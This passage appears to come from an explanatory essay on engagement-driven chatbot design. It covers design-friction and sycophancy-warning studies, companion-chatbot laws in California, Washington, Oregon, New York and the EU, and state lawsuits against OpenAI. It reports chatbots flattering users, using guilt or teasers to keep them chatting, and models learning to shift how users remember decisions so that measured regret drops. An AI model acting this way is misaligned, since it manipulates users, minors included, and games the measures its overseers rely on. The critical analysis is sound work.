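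A stronger approach is to make each exchange take more effort. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward versions of it, and alone. The awkward versions were meant to keep people thinking for themselves, not to reduce their use of the chatbot. Participants rated their sense that the writing was their own at an average of 2.00 on a five-point scale when they used the ordinary chatbot.

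| What the design required | Increase in sense of ownership |
|---|---|
| Reading the reply while holding down four keys | 1.00 |
| Drafting an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
| Unlocking the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| Working with one sentence per reply | 1.38 |
| Writing at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| Answering the chatbot's questions, with no answers in return | 2.25 |
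| Writing without a chatbot | 2.71 |

The questioning chatbot also helped people remember what they had written. Their average recall score was 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for writing alone.

All six designs increased workload and frustration, and writing with each took longer on average than writing without a chatbot. Some participants found ways round them, including one who met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters. Outside the study, many people would probably switch to another chatbot, which the participants couldn't do.

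The one-sentence design also shows that message counts can be badly misleading. People sent it an average of 6.04 messages per task, compared with 2.13 for the ordinary chatbot, because they had to ask for their paragraph piece by piece. Many users found it more frustrating, yet a company that measured engagement by counting messages would have recorded nearly three times as much.

### Warning people about flattery

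A warning label is much less intrusive. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw no label. For the others, a banner stayed above the conversation:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot was AI and might agree with users even when they were wrong.
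- The same warning, plus a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings didn't significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People also felt just as well understood. The researchers suggest that a warning affects people's deliberate judgement of the chatbot, while flattery influences them by making them feel understood.

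The paper's title makes a firmer claim than the data support. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the margins of error allow for reductions of about 0.2. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, so they can't rule out an effect that large. The effects on trust weren't much larger, so the experiment is weak evidence that labels change perceptions more than they change influence. It is better evidence that a label won't remove most of the problem.

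### What California removed from its law

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and must tell people they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

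An earlier version of the bill would have regulated engagement itself. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Slot machines use unpredictable rewards to keep people playing.

The enacted law has no such clause. Legislators had already removed it by the version of 4 September 2025, which the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) describes without explaining the removal, though it mentions other cuts. They had also replaced independent audits with self-reporting and limited the three-hour reminders to known minors. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support and warned that the weakened bill could give families "a false sense of protection". A coalition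 of trade groups still found the bill too broad, and asked whether a chatbot that conducts mock job interviews would count as meeting a user's "social needs", part of the definition of a companion.

The reminder probably comes too late for most sessions. The same analysis cites an estimate that the average Character.ai user spends about two hours a day on the app. Even if they spent that time in one sitting, they would finish an hour before the first reminder.

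### Laws that name the techniques

Washington and Oregon have since passed laws that go further than California's on engagement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The House version of Washington's bill, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington Legislature, 2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep "manipulative engagement techniques" from minors. These include excessive praise designed to prolong use, prompts to come back for emotional support, and displays of loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave.

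The last of these closely matches some of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps, such as claiming to need the user. It doesn't clearly cover hinting that there is one more thing to say, which kept people chatting longest. A court might still include such hints because the list only gives examples, but the bill concerns techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, and a hint can work through curiosity alone.

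Oregon's law restores part of what California dropped. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires reasonable measures to stop AI companions from giving minors rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent. The rule covers only rewards and affirmations given for those purposes, and purpose may be hard to prove. Chai's reward model could have learned to favour affirmations because they kept people writing, without anyone at the company intending it. A prosecutor or parent would then have to argue that choosing the engagement measure was enough to show purpose.

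The first of New York's two laws applies to users of any age and requires companion apps to say they aren't human at the start of a conversation and every three hours, as the National Law Review explains. It also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

The second, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) includes "flattery or sycophancy" among them, whether or not the company intended it. It also bans output that optimises engagement in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. That wording could allow a teaser that prolongs a conversation without breaking any safety rule.

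| Law | In force from | Main terms on engagement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | 5 November 2025 | Regular notices that the companion isn't human | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Break reminders for known minors | Lawsuits by people harmed, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | No manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Private lawsuits and consumer protection law |
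| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | No rewards or affirmations meant to maximise minors' time | Private lawsuits |
| New York, second law | 1 January 2027 | No flattery of minors, and no engagement optimisation that overrides safety guardrails | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

New York's second law covers companion apps and any other generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, except tools confined to purposes such as customer service. It also affects adults, because an operator may offer the banned features only after using an approved method to establish that a user isn't a minor. An adult who refuses an age check should therefore get the restricted version.

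The law doesn't define flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories were vague and raised the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). That line is hard to draw because common tests for sycophancy also penalise tact, as Isley and colleagues show. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot curt with teenagers.

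Another clause could do harm by prohibiting a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or well-being that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would limit the attachment that memory can encourage. But on a plain reading, a chatbot that learned yesterday that a teenager was suicidal couldn't take that into account today.

California has brought back audits in a separate law. Levy reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. An auditor can find problems that no legislator thought to list, but only if the auditor can see how the company chose its model.

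### Europe's ban and the American lawsuits

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

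Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to both adults and children, and it covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. However, it prohibits a technique only if it distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that talked a user out of taking essential medicine might meet that test, but one that kept her chatting for another minute after she said goodbye almost certainly wouldn't. Harm that builds up over hundreds of pleasant conversations would be hard to trace to any one technique.

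In the United States, the most direct legal challenge to engagement-driven design uses older consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety, and they want damages, penalties and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users, including parental controls, and would keep working with experts.

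Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. The states have a recent precedent in social media, where Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The states haven't yet proved their claims. OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o shows that it released a flattering model because users liked it, but not that it designed the flattery to increase time spent. Internal records could show whether it did, and a lawsuit can force a company to produce them. If the cases reach that stage, the states could ask for the A/B test results and performance targets that Georgetown Law suggested policymakers request.

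### Paternalism, warmth and lost revenue

The main objection to all these measures is that adults should be free to choose the chatbot they like. Anderson and colleagues accept the risk of paternalism and would limit it by letting users opt in, see the reasons for any pushback and switch the mode off. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. But ordinary chatbots steer people too, through training that users didn't choose and mostly can't see.

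The objection is stronger when a measure removes something people value for good reason. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and a lonely person may find comfort in a friendly chatbot. New York's second law bars minors' chatbots from implying a personal relationship and from asking unprompted questions about feelings. That would prevent some manipulation, but it would also rule out a simple "How are you feeling today?" Rules against particular acts, such as making someone feel guilty for leaving, remove much less that users value.

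The cost in revenue is uncertain. The sycophancy warnings made people less inclined to return, and the router that gave ChatGPT users slower, more careful answers reportedly reduced daily use. But an instruction favouring honesty over agreement did best on next-day return in one of Ash's tests. The cost probably also depends on how a company makes money. Extra messages help a business that sells advertising or charges by use, but if it sells flat-rate subscriptions, they mainly add computing costs unless they also persuade people to keep paying.

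### Well-being as another proxy

The answers to Anderson and colleagues' follow-up questions would be a new proxy for well-being, and people who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users regret following a chatbot's advice. If 10% of them answer the survey, along with 30% of the other 800, the company gets replies from 20 people with regrets and 240 without. The survey would put the regret rate at 7.7%, when the true rate is 20%.

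A model trained to reduce regret could also learn to change how people remember a decision. If the baker's business failed, a chatbot could lower her regret by helping her recover, or by persuading her that the failure was someone else's fault. Carroll and colleagues identified this weakness in rewards based on a person's final judgement. Asking about regret after six months makes such influence harder but doesn't rule it out, especially if she talks to the chatbot every day.

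Anderson and colleagues suggest adding established psychological questionnaires and outcomes specific to the decision to the follow-ups. For the baker, those outcomes might include her savings and whether she would advise a friend to do the same. Collecting such details intrudes on privacy, so they recommend asking only volunteers and gathering as little as possible. Relying on volunteers makes the sample smaller and less representative.

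A company could lower the risk by keeping these measures out of the reward and using them only to decide whether to release a finished model. Training would then not directly reward a model for exploiting their flaws. Repeated selection could still favour models that score well for the wrong reasons, as it can with return visits, so the company would need to change the questions from time to time and have people read some of the conversations behind the scores.
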